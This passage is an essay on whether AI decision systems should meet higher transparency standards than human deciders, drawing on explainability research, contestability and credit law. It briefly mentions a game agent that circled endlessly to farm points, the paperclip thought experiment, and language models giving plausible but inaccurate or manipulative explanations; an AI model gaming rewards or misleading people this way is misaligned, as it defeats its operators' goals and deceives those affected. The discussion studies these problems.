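People can experiment on a machine's decision in ways they cannot on a person's, and this is a stronger reason to doubt that the two are equally opaque. A clerk can rerun the applicant's file through the machine without the recent move, but nobody can do this with the officer. He would remember the file and might guess the purpose of the test, and giving an altered copy to a colleague would show only how the colleague decides. Researchers can also inspect and change a network's internal activity, and they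 have done so to test whether language models' reports about themselves depend on that activity.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare how people and AI systems explain decisions. People can usually explain a decision afterwards without having planned to, and they can answer questions that nobody foresaw. But their answers may be inaccurate, and social pressure can affect both their decisions and their explanations. An AI system can reproduce its decisions exactly, and social pressure does not affect it. However, engineers have to decide in advance what it will store and which human concepts its explanations will use.

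This preparation can be difficult. If someone sues a lender for age discrimination and the lender never recorded ages, engineers can't tell which other features stood in for age. A model may reconstruct someone's age or sex from shopping data, so it is unsafe to assume, as people often do with a human decider, that it could not have used a fact it wasn't given. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore think that organisations must collect sensitive facts to check that their systems do not misuse them. It can also be hard to vary one factor alone. To test whether a face-recognition system treats men and women differently, an engineer would need two faces alike in every way except gender.

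Some of this 2017 comparison no longer holds for every system. A language model can answer an unforeseen question in words, though the answer may be plausible without being accurate. Opinions planted in a prompt can change its decisions, which looks rather like the effect of social pressure. One rerun isn't enough if the software picks words at random.

Whether machines are at least as transparent as people therefore depends on what someone wants to know. The officer can explain what he meant by "unstable" in the file, while the formula has nothing comparable to clarify. But he may not know whether the applicant's accent affected his decision. The formula has no input for accent, so the bank can rule out a direct effect, and it can check whether its records of defaults or moves stand in for accent. Zerilli and colleagues, defending a common standard, wrote that they knew of nobody who had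 argued that algorithms have *greater* potential for transparency than people. These tests weaken that remark, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues had described several such advantages of algorithms two years earlier.

### Is equal transparency enough?

Hill argues that even if machines are as transparent as people, this is not enough. Two decision-makers might reveal equally little, yet the hidden part of one could be far more dangerous. As an extreme example, Hill uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI system that turns the universe into paper clips because of how it carries out its instructions. Hill says nobody would choose such a system, however opaque people are. If a machine could give plausible reasons after the event, such a danger would only be harder to see.

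Hill makes the same point about discrimination. People will remain prejudiced in predictable ways, whereas AI systems may produce new kinds of prejudice, hidden in new ways. Hill calls human opacity stable, uniform and relatively safe. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, while engineers build AI systems quickly, for different purposes and from very different data.

Self-driving cars provide some evidence that machines make unfamiliar mistakes. Reed and colleagues discuss a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which the software apparently mistook another vehicle for part of the sky, and say that no human driver would make that error for that reason. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, mentions Tesla cars that slowed down on a motorway because they took the full moon for an orange traffic light. Most people know roughly how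 tiredness or drink affects a driver and can plan for it, but it would have been hard to plan for a car confusing the moon with a traffic light.

One reply is that human judgement is less uniform than Hill suggests, since federal judges who read identical files chose very different sentences. A better reply is that explaining each decision may do little to prevent unfamiliar failures. Engineers discovered the moon problem by watching what the cars did, and a bank is more likely to discover a strange prejudice by testing its model on thousands of files than by writing longer refusal letters. Hill's argument is therefore a good reason for engineers and regulators to examine new systems closely, but a weaker reason to give every applicant a fuller explanation.

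The argument for demanding more of machines also doesn't apply to all of them. The loan formula gives the same result in every branch every day, so it is more stable and uniform than any group of loan officers. Hill would presumably agree, since the paper states that the higher demand is not due to AI systems being nonhuman. If a new kind of person had hidden thought processes as varied and unpredictable as those of AI systems, Hill would not trust them with decisions either. This is a single standard, under which unfamiliar decision-makers have to reveal more than familiar ones.

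#### Two kinds of situation that call for more

In 2022, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in two kinds of situation. One is when explaining what the system did requires knowing how engineers designed it. The other is when nobody can predict the system's decisions by attributing beliefs and reasons to it.

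Their example of a design explanation comes from the Lion Air crash of 2018, which killed 189 people. Software on the Boeing 737 Max relied heavily on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle. When the sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, one could say that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. But many designs could have led to the same false belief, and investigators needed to know that this one had no protection against a single faulty sensor.

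Günther and Kasirzadeh build a general argument on this case. Zerilli and colleagues agree that important decisions should be as transparent as they can reasonably be made. Engineers can often explain how an algorithm's design led to a decision, but scientists can seldom do the same for a brain. This is a default reason to ask for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Engineers can also change an algorithm much more easily than anyone can rewire a brain, which makes people more responsible for what algorithms do. Other considerations can outweigh the default, such as the benefits of a powerful system that nobody can explain.

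A defender of equal treatment could answer that people already look beneath the level of beliefs when a human fails. After a pilot's mistake, investigators check for illness, alcohol and lack of sleep. Günther and Kasirzadeh themselves mention patients whose neurological condition makes them swear involuntarily, and nobody would explain this by a desire to insult people. Investigators could then follow the same rule for people and machines, which is to look wherever the fault might be. The rule would still produce more detailed explanations for machines, because investigators can examine more of their inner workings.

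In the other kind of situation, the system is what Günther and Kasirzadeh call a proper black box. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 pixel values. One of its important internal features is a combination such as x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, where each x is the colour of a pixel. Nobody has a word for this combination, so nobody can say what the network "believes" when its value is high. Dennett held that people should attribute a belief to a system only if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Knowing that the network would have detected a dog if one pixel had been blue hardly helps to predict its output for the next picture. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that only a design explanation is available for such systems.

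The argument is more convincing for pictures than for loan files, because a default or a recent move means something to the applicant however the model processes it, and a clerk can check what the model would decide without it. Language models are less clear-cut. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' explanations helped other models predict their decisions, so attributing reasons to them may sometimes pass Dennett's test. Asking for a design explanation of a true black box also has a practical problem, since the explanation might describe hundreds of thousands of units and be no use to the person affected. In that case, a demand for transparency would lead a bank to choose another model without getting anyone an explanation of this one.

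### Scale, answerability and privacy

Many people would accept less explanation from a loan officer than from a model because the model decides so many more cases. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people's decisions also affect a great many others. A national supreme court's rulings bind everyone in the country, and a leader who sends an army to war affects soldiers, their families and many others. They say that a larger effect means higher stakes, which call for more transparency from people and machines alike.

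This reply leaves out how a model repeats its mistakes. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan officers, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being prejudiced against some group. About ten of them will be, and a member of the group who meets one of them can try another officer. If the bank instead uses a single model with a 1 per cent chance of containing the prejudice, the average harm is the same, but there is a 1 per cent chance that nobody in the group can get a fair decision from that bank.

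Explanation also costs less per decision when a system makes many decisions. A £100,000 investigation adds 10 pence to the cost of each decision by a model that decides a million cases, but £100 to each decision by an officer who decides 1,000. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give cost as one reason why junior doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues while experienced doctors do not. By that reasoning, a bank could owe a more thorough investigation of its model than of any single officer. Zerilli and colleagues could accept this without giving up their principle if they count the stakes of all the model's decisions together.

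#### Who can answer for a decision

One objection is that a manager can question a loan officer and dismiss him if his answers are bad, but no one can shame or fine a formula. Zerilli and colleagues answer that penalties are needed only because human motives can lead people astray. In their view, machines lack such motives, so penalties merely make up for a human disadvantage.

Buckner's own examples make this doubtful. He mentions a program that learned to circle endlessly in a boat-racing game because that earned points. He uses it to argue that people exploit badly designed rewards too, but it also shows that training can give a machine something like a bad incentive. Penalties are also only part of what makes people answerable. When a manager asks an officer what he meant, the officer may reveal a mistake that the bank can correct.

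Buijsman makes a related point about a question from the ethicist Alex London, who asks why AI should meet a higher standard when people explain their decisions so imperfectly. Buijsman replies that other people can still decide whether they agree with an imperfect explanation. Explaining takes effort, so Buijsman suspects that people began to explain important decisions because it improved those decisions. This is plausible, but people might also keep explaining because it makes their decisions look respectable.

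The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that institutions make human decisions more reliable and transparent than individual psychology would suggest. Judges, for example, follow legal norms, and other people check their work. Zerilli and colleagues accept that committee members must justify their views to each other, but doubt that this guarantees good justifications. They cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let someone copy five pages first if she said "because I have to make copies". However, that empty reason made no difference when she had twenty pages, so the experiment is weak evidence about serious decisions.

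The strongest reply to the argument from answerability is that a bank can answer for its model, because it chose the software and the cut-off and a court can fine it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think that AI systems should be able to explain their decisions wherever the law would require a person to, partly to stop people from hiding behind machines. But a manager who doesn't know how the model treats recent moves can't give the applicant a useful answer, even if he accepts the blame. Answerability still requires explanations, although they may come from the bank's staff instead of the model.

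#### What people may keep private

Günther and Kasirzadeh briefly suggest another reason for holding people and machines to different standards: people have a right to privacy that machines lack. Even if a scanner could reveal why a loan officer refused someone, most people would object to scanning him after every decision.

Privacy doesn't protect everything about the officer's work. The bank can require him to write down his reasons and can compare his decisions with those of his colleagues. Opening up a machine can also expose people. In the car-insurance example that Zerilli and colleagues borrow, a customer is given a similar case as an explanation and learns details about Claire, including her age, how far she drives and the accident she had. A bank could avoid much of this by testing its model with altered inputs, which can be done without revealing what is inside, as Doshi-Velez and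 colleagues point out. The argument from privacy shows only that one serious objection to looking inside people does not apply to machines, not how much explanation anyone deserves.

### Raising the standard for people

If it is unfair to demand more from machines than from people, demanding more from people could also remove the unfairness. Bonezzi and colleagues note that judges, recruiters and doctors routinely make important decisions without explaining how they reached them. If people accept this only because they wrongly think they understand such decisions, the human standard may be too low to apply to machines.

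A bank could require an officer to record his reasons before he talks to the applicant, or have a second officer independently decide a sample of the same files. Many medical providers already require doctors to write notes on each visit, although this takes time. These measures would leave better evidence for anyone who later questions a decision. They would not reveal every influence, and no rule can make an officer forget a file so that he can decide it again. A standard identical in every detail would therefore either require the impossible of people or leave out tests that are easy to run on machines.

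Zerilli and colleagues prefer a standard that depends on what is at stake. When little is at stake, as with film recommendations, they would require only a suitable qualification for a person or a certificate for a machine. For decisions such as parole or medical screening, they would add regular performance checks, which might include independent reviews and published reasons. They make one exception for machines that become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They think a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified then, since there would be little point in using machines that were no better than people. They see no similar case for requiring better explanations from machines, because they do not think machines have more potential for transparency than people do.

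Doshi-Velez and colleagues also recommend a similar standard for machines and people for now, but say this could change. Their comparison suggests that meeting the same demand could require different work for each. If a bank had to show that applicants' accents did not affect its loans, it could test its model by changing any feature that might stand in for accent. For a loan officer, it could compare his approval rates across several hundred files, or give him only written applications so that he never heard applicants speak. Comparing approval rates might reveal a pattern, and written applications would protect later applicants, but neither would show whether he had refused a particular applicant because of her accent.

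## What explanations do for the people who receive them

*The Case Against Explainability* identifies four purposes that giving reasons serves in law: improving decisions, letting people defend themselves through a fair procedure, respecting people as agents who act for reasons, and strengthening the decider's authority. Some of these effects depend on the decider being human. A loan officer who has to give reasons may read the file more carefully, but the bank's formula produces the same result whether or not anyone will explain it. The paper concludes that explaining an AI system's decisions to the people affected serves only the last purpose well, and that strengthening authority in this way could harm them.

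### Catching a model's mistakes

Many organisations have a person check a model's advice before acting on it. An explanation might improve this check by showing when the model has relied on something irrelevant. Researchers test this by comparing people who see only the model's prediction with people who also see an explanation.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI). People who received predictions with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, so the average person with this help outperformed about 70 per cent of people without it. Most of the benefit apparently came from the predictions, since adding explanations improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations over predictions alone. The average person who received both outperformed about 54 per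 cent of people who received only predictions.

Even this figure may be too high. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias the gain was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. The gain did not differ significantly between people who saw feature attributions, counterfactual explanations or similar past cases.

Explanations that help only a little on average could still help a lot when the model is wrong, which is when a check matters most. To test this, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a trial, published in 2023, in which 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, using written cases and chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from models with a systematic bias, and about half the clinicians also saw images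 that highlighted what the model had relied on.

| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the damage from biased models by about 2 points. This could be chance, but the data are also compatible with a benefit of up to 7 points. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* adds that the explanatory images showed the biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians still followed much of the models' bad advice.

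A more recent review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similar result among specialists. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with a model's prediction, and then with highlighted images as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and to 88.5 per cent with the images, but the second gain was not significant and might have come from seeing the scan again.

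Explanations can also make people trust wrong predictions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by language models to be more or less persuasive. The explanations made people follow the predictions more often but didn't make their decisions more accurate on average. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. Persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide.

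### When explanations help

One reason for these results is that an explanation often contains little that helps people tell a model's correct predictions from its mistakes. An officer reviewing the bank's refusals, for example, would see the same explanation for all 100 people with a default and a recent move, so he could not use it to find the 20 who would have repaid. But if he knows that one applicant moved for a new job, learning that the model counted the move against her might give him a reason to question her score.

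*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) supports this account. It reanalysed two experiments by estimating how much useful information explanations could add to what people already knew. All three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions when the task was to detect deceptive texts, but they helped little when it was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they offered almost nothing that readers had missed. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.

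Explanations can also help people decide when to hand a task over. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts who had learned how an AI system makes predictions in general became better at judging their own ability to do the task. They then delegated more tasks to the system and chose better which ones to delegate. This benefit came from a global explanation shown at the start, whereas most of the disappointing results concern explanations of single predictions.

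People might learn to use explanations better if they found out which of their decisions were right, but few experiments have tested this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) identified ten studies that gave participants such feedback during the main task, and only four of them included explanations.

### Explaining a model's bias

An explanation could instead warn people that a model is unfair. In November 2026, Daish, Dix and colleagues reported in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* that such warnings made people's own decisions fairer. They asked 48 non-expert Americans to grant or deny parole to candidates whose profiles they had adapted from real criminal records, adjusting the records so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history and reoffending.

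Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice from an AI system, and 32 with both advice and a chart. The chart showed how biased the system supposedly was against an ethnic group and which features contributed to the bias. There was no real system, and the researchers arranged for the advice to be right half the time and generated the charts from random numbers.

Each participant's accuracy gap was the difference in accuracy between their decisions about black and white candidates, regardless of which group they judged more accurately. The average gap was 26.6 points when people decided alone, 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with the charts. The gap between male and female candidates fell in a similar way, although the charts only concerned ethnicity.

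However, a gap measured like this tends to shrink as people make more decisions, even if they are unbiased. Suppose someone is right about 60 per cent of candidates, whatever their race. Over 8 decisions, 4 about each group, luck alone would produce an average gap of about 27 percentage points. It would produce about 19 points over 16 decisions and 14 over 32. These figures are so close to the reported ones that the number of decisions could account for most or all of the improvement. Daish and colleagues say that before the study they simulated the effect of having different numbers of decisions and found it non-significant, but giving people the same number each time would have been safer.

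The charts did not change overall accuracy, which stayed at about 60 per cent. The study also measured the share of each participant's parole denials that were correct, meaning that the candidate later reoffended. The average share rose from 45 per cent without the charts to 63 per cent with them. This rise is also hard to interpret. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so with 60 per cent accuracy, more than half of all denials must have been correct. The average could be as low as 45 per cent only because participants who denied parole once or twice counted as much as those who did so often. The study is therefore weak evidence that fairness explanations work, but it is a good reason to test them with real models.

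### Challenging a decision

An applicant may be better able than the bank's staff to find a mistake, because she knows her own circumstances. Suppose the bank tells her, truthfully, that she would have got the loan without her recent move. She then knows that the move changed the decision, but not whether it should have. That depends on whether people with a default and a recent move repay less often, and on whether she resembles them in the ways that affect repayment.

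Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make this argument precise. They judge a decision by the decider's own aims, so if a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, they call its refusal of any such person normatively incorrect. They also ask what the applicant's true features justify, because nobody can know in advance who will repay. A refusal is epistemically incorrect if the actual probability of repayment, given those features, is above the bank's cut-off. Refusing the 20 people who would have repaid was normatively incorrect, but it was epistemically correct given only their defaults and moves, because the probability of repayment was 0.2.

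People often compare an explanation with their own sense of what is reasonable. The applicant might learn that her neighbour, who has the same default but has not moved, got a loan, and think that two such similar people should get the same decision. Even if she is right, this shows only that the bank decided one of the two cases wrongly, and the mistake might have been approving the neighbour.

The same problem arises if LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's score. That seems backwards, and it may mean the model is inaccurate for some applicants like her, but correcting the error could still leave her below the cut-off. Freiesleben and his colleagues prove that such conflicts between an explanation and what we would expect show only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case. Most models make errors somewhere, so this is a poor reason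 to reverse a particular decision.

One proposal identifies three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The simplest is a mistake in the data, such as a recorded move that never happened. To use this evidence, an applicant would need to see her file and run the model with corrected values.

Another is relevant information that the model ignores. The bank's records include 20 people with a default who had moved for a new job, and 15 of them repaid, so proof of a new job would raise her probability of repaying from 0.2 to 0.75. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, using more evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions. Refusing all 100 people is the wrong decision for 20 of them. Lending only to the 20 who had moved for jobs would halve the number of wrong decisions to 10, with 5 wrong approvals and 5 wrong refusals.

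Banks usually have no statistics on the new evidence an applicant brings, so she has to persuade someone that it matters. Dishonest applicants might try this too. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their account works best when the applicant and the bank both want an accurate decision.

The remaining kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity. If seven of ten equally good models would refuse the applicant and three would approve her, at least three of the ten are wrong about what her features justify. A model picked at random from the ten therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. This doesn't mean that her refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, because if refusal is the right answer, the mistaken models are the three that would have approved her. Disagreement among good models is a reason to look at her case again, but by itself it's a weaker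 reason to reverse the decision than an incorrect record is.

### What counterfactual explanations let people challenge

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. In their view, an explanation helps someone contest a decision if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to overturn the decision. By this standard, counterfactual explanations are sometimes useful, particularly when they reveal discrimination.

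Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. To challenge these decisions, he would have needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also have had to show that his illness had lowered his score and did not affect his work. Someone who learned that she would have got an interview if she were white would need much less other evidence to challenge the decision.

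An explanation meant to help people get a better result next time is unlikely to reveal discrimination. Such explanations concern things people can change, such as work experience, whereas complaints of discrimination usually concern things they can't, such as race or age. The same decision can be explained truthfully by "you would have got the job with another year's experience" and by "you would have got the job if you were white". An employer that could choose between them would have an obvious motive to mention only experience.

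Checking every way a decision might depend on features that should not count can also take many explanations. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing race and sex separately would miss this. With ten such yes/no features, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check for each person.

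Counterfactual explanations can also help someone show that a generally accurate model is wrong about them. Huang and Grote imagine that a model predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun, and that the prediction would change if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual reason for the prediction doesn't apply to him. The explanation is useful to him only because he knows about his thalassemia and how iron links diet to fatigue.

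An explanation is an inefficient way to find a simple recording error. Huang and Grote give the example of a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. A counterfactual explanation might reveal the error if it happened to mention a ratio that she already satisfies, but the bank could find the error more reliably by showing her its record and asking whether it was right.

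Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, which would stop an organisation from giving only convenient explanations. The limit is necessary because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. People may also not know what to ask, much as a patient with a headache may not think to mention a change of routine, so Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who understand the model and the relevant law. Case workers would make explanations more useful but also more expensive.

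### Why acceptance is poor evidence

People may be less likely to challenge a decision once they have an explanation. In November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reported an experiment by researchers in Dublin in which 859 British adults imagined losing a court case that a judge had decided with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation.

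On a seven-point scale, people rated their confidence that the process was reliable at 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 for people who learned how the AI worked and 4.33 for those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Much of the increase in trust was related to people feeling that the court had treated them with respect.

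Making people feel respected can be worthwhile in itself, and some of the appeals they decide not to make would have failed. But explaining how a system works in general reduced people's intention to appeal nearly as much as explaining the ruling did, even though a general explanation gives almost no evidence about whether the ruling was right. People's acceptance therefore can't show that an explanation is true or that a decision is correct. A false explanation could have the same effect if it seemed equally respectful. If the loan officer refused the applicant because he disliked her accent, but sympathetically told her it was because of her default, she might thank him and not appeal.

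To learn whether explanations help people judge decisions, researchers would have to include some wrong decisions in their studies. A good explanation should reduce appeals against correct rulings more than appeals against incorrect ones. If it reduces both equally, it benefits a court that wants fewer appeals but harms people with good grounds to appeal. *The Case Against Explainability* raises a similar concern about language models, which could help organisations produce explanations that manipulate people.

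### Testing accuracy instead

If explanations do so little to reveal mistakes, testing whether a model's decisions are right might be better. In a 2019 article about medicine, Alex London argued that a system's proven accuracy can matter more than anyone's ability to explain its results. Doctors used aspirin for decades before scientists understood how it relieves pain, and scientists still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors had good evidence that both drugs worked, and refusing to use them until someone could explain them would have harmed patients.

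Convincing explanations can also be harmful. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these heartbeats were associated with sudden death. The reasoning was plausible, but a large trial found that patients taking the drugs died more often than those taking a placebo.

Under a similar policy for AI, independent experts would test models and monitor them in use, as regulators do with medicines. Applicants wouldn't need to understand the model, only to know that competent people had checked it. Huang and Grote accept that testing can establish a model's reliability without examining its inner workings, but only under certain conditions, one of which is that the test cases come from the same population as the people it will be used to assess.

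That condition can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the bank opens a branch in a town where a new hospital has attracted many workers, and 80 of every 100 applicants with a default and a recent move have moved for a job. If those who moved for a job and those who moved for other reasons each repay at the same rate as before, about 61 of the 100 would repay, but the formula still gives them all 0.2. The bank would refuse them all, so its later records would not reveal the mistake. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse. An explanation that drew attention to the move might prompt someone to investigate, but it wouldn't show that repayment rates had changed.

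An accurate system can also be biased if the bank, hospital or court measures the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an American program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. At the same predicted cost, black patients were sicker than white patients, because less money had been spent on their care. The program could therefore pass a test of its cost predictions and still underestimate black patients' needs. The researchers found the problem by comparing the program's scores with patients' health, so the example shows the need for better tests more clearly than the need for explanations.

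Errors in individual cases are a harder problem for London's argument, because people can't tell from a model's good track record whether it is wrong about them. The same is true of drugs, but a doctor can see that a patient isn't getting better and try another treatment. If a bank refuses someone who would have repaid, nothing happens afterwards to reveal the mistake. If Yaojun had only a certificate of the model's accuracy, he couldn't use what he knows about his iron levels.

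### Showing that a decision is right

Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu accept that people need more than a model's track record, but deny that they need to know how the model works. In a 2026 paper they propose "justifiable AI", in which one program recommends a decision and another writes an argument that the decision is correct. The argument doesn't have to describe how the first program arrived at its recommendation.

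The paper's main example is Dave, who has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him more time but would leave him unable to enjoy food, which is central to his culture and his idea of a good life. A program recommends palliative care partly because of his ethnic group, which happens to correlate with preferences like his. Learning this wouldn't help him decide, and might lead him to reject the recommendation for a bad reason. He would be better off if a program pointed out how much he would lose if he could no longer enjoy food.

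Muralidharan and Savulescu apply the same reasoning to challenges. A decision should be judged by whether it meets the right standards, and knowing how a model reached it isn't enough to determine that. Freiesleben and colleagues come to a similar conclusion, but they would give the applicant evidence she could use against the bank, such as her file and the decisions of other models. Muralidharan and Savulescu would instead give the bank's staff and the applicant an argument to assess.

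They consider an awkward case for their own view. A bank's program refuses Sam, a black man with a credit score of 680, and gives the justification that his score is below 720. That would be a reasonable standard if it applied to everyone, but the program typically refuses similar white applicants only when their scores fall to around 660. They reply that regularly checking the bank's justifications for consistency would expose the unfairness without anyone inspecting the program. This is a good way for an auditor to find the problem, but Sam sees only his own justification, which looks reasonable. If he learned that the bank would have approved him had he been white, he would immediately have grounds for a complaint.

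Muralidharan and Savulescu also expect justifiable AI to make decisions more reliable, because an argument for a wrong decision will probably contain a false claim or faulty reasoning that an expert can spot. The experiment with persuasive explanations casts doubt on this, since people relied more on wrong predictions when the predictions came with arguments. Experts might do better, but their ability to spot such errors would need testing before a hospital relied on it.

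### The right to explanation

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a different reason for explaining decisions. People have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them. They need this ability most when dealing with institutions that have power over them and that they can't easily avoid, such as employers, lenders and welfare offices. To use it, they must understand the rules well enough to plan ahead and to object when something goes wrong.

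Vredenburgh argues that people therefore have a right to know both how an institution's rules lead to its decisions and why the institution considers those rules justified. The bank might tell the loan applicant that a recent move counts heavily against people with a default, and that it uses this rule because only one in five such people repay. She could then wait before reapplying, or reply that she had moved for a new job. A counterfactual explanation alone would give her only the effect of the move, and an argument written by a separate program might not include the move.

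The experiments with clinicians show that explanations seldom help a professional correct a model. Vredenburgh is concerned with what people can do for themselves, so these weak results don't count directly against her view. However, her argument does depend on people being able to understand and use what they learn, and Huang and Grote's examples suggest that many would need help. Vredenburgh proposes case workers to provide it and thinks the burden of protecting the right is tolerable.

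Her critics think explanations would cost too much or that most people could not use them. Some would rely on independent testing instead. Huang and Grote reply that this would leave people without a way to act for themselves. Regulators might make the bank's model more accurate for everyone, but the applicant would still not know that she should mention her new job.

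## What the law asks of human and machine deciders

Vredenburgh's right to explanation is moral. Legal rights to explanation vary with the country and the kind of decision, and in Europe they often depend on whether the decision involved a computer.

### Which people have to give reasons

Juries decide very serious matters, usually without giving reasons. In England and the United States, the law also makes it hard to question jurors after the verdict. In *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010), a man convicted of murdering a politician complained that the jury had given no reasons. The European Court of Human Rights held that a fair trial does not require a jury to give reasons, but that the defendant must be able to understand the verdict, for example from the indictment and the judge's precise questions to the jurors. Belgium lost because the jurors had answered only short, general questions.

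American courts generally refuse to hear jurors' evidence about their deliberations. In 2017 the Supreme Court made an exception for racial bias, in a case where a juror had told the others he thought the defendant was guilty because he was Mexican. The exception doesn't help when a juror keeps his bias to himself, because nobody can then use it to challenge the verdict.

Judges sitting without a jury usually have to give reasons. An American federal judge must state in open court why she chose a particular sentence. Public authorities often have a similar duty. American agencies must normally give brief grounds when they deny an application, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges EU bodies to give reasons for their decisions. English law places no general duty on public authorities to give reasons, but judges impose one where they think fairness requires it, as they did in 1993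 for prisoners who wanted to know why they had to serve a certain minimum term.

Private employers usually do not have to tell rejected candidates anything. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin, without an interview, and she asked whom it had hired. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that she had no right to know. But it added that a national court could consider a complete refusal to give information when deciding whether there were grounds to presume discrimination.

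### Stated reasons and real motives

When the law requires reasons, courts mostly treat them as justifications. They ask whether the facts and rules the decider cited support the outcome, and seldom ask whether they actually led him to it. In the leading American case, *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture under oath about how he had reached a decision on fees at a stockyard, including how much of the record he had read. The Supreme Court said he should not have been questioned this way, and compared him to a judge, who also may not be questioned about his mental processes.

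Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, and can't uphold it on a better ground that the agency's lawyers thought of later. If the same rule applied to the loan officer, and he had written only "recently moved", the bank could not defend his refusal by pointing to the default. The rule doesn't test whether the original reason was sincere.

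Real motives matter more when someone alleges bad faith or discrimination. In 2019 the Supreme Court considered the government's plan to ask about citizenship in the census. Officials said they needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. The Court compared this explanation with the government's internal records, concluded that it was contrived, and sent the matter back.

An American employer accused of discrimination normally has to offer a legitimate reason for the decision. The worker can then try to show that the reason is a pretext, for example by finding that the employer hired other people with the same supposed fault. Likewise, an applicant who suspected that a loan officer had rejected her because of her accent could look for people he had approved who also had a default and a recent move but had a different accent. This evidence comes from a pattern of decisions, so it doesn't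 depend on the officer knowing why he made them.

Courts can also excuse a machine's opacity when a person has justified the decision. Górski cites the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a risk score from COMPAS. The courts accepted that the company behind COMPAS could keep its method secret because the judge had a separate rationale for the sentence. They thereby treated the judge's reasons as complete without the score. If the score had changed how the judge saw Loomis's record, those reasons would have omitted its influence.

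### The American rule for refused credit

American lenders must explain why they refuse credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, impose this duty. A lender normally has 30 days to respond to a completed application. If it refuses, it must either state its specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score is not enough. A clerk who could tell her only that she scored 0.2 and needed 0.5 would therefore not comply.

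The official commentary on Regulation B applies the duty to give reasons separately to scoring systems and to human judgement. If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. If a person decides, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. In both cases, the explanation should be faithful to how the decision was made, not just plausible.

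It is much easier to check whether the stated reason was the real one when the decision came from the formula. An inspector can calculate whether a recent move lowered the applicant's score. If a loan officer read about the default but refused her because of her accent, a letter citing the default would match the file, and an inspector would need other evidence to show that the stated reason was false.

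The letter can also be very short. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is acceptable wording. The loan applicant might receive a letter listing "delinquent past credit obligations" and "length of residence". Both reasons are true, but she would not learn that either one alone would have left her above the cut-off, or that she could solve the problem by staying at her current address.

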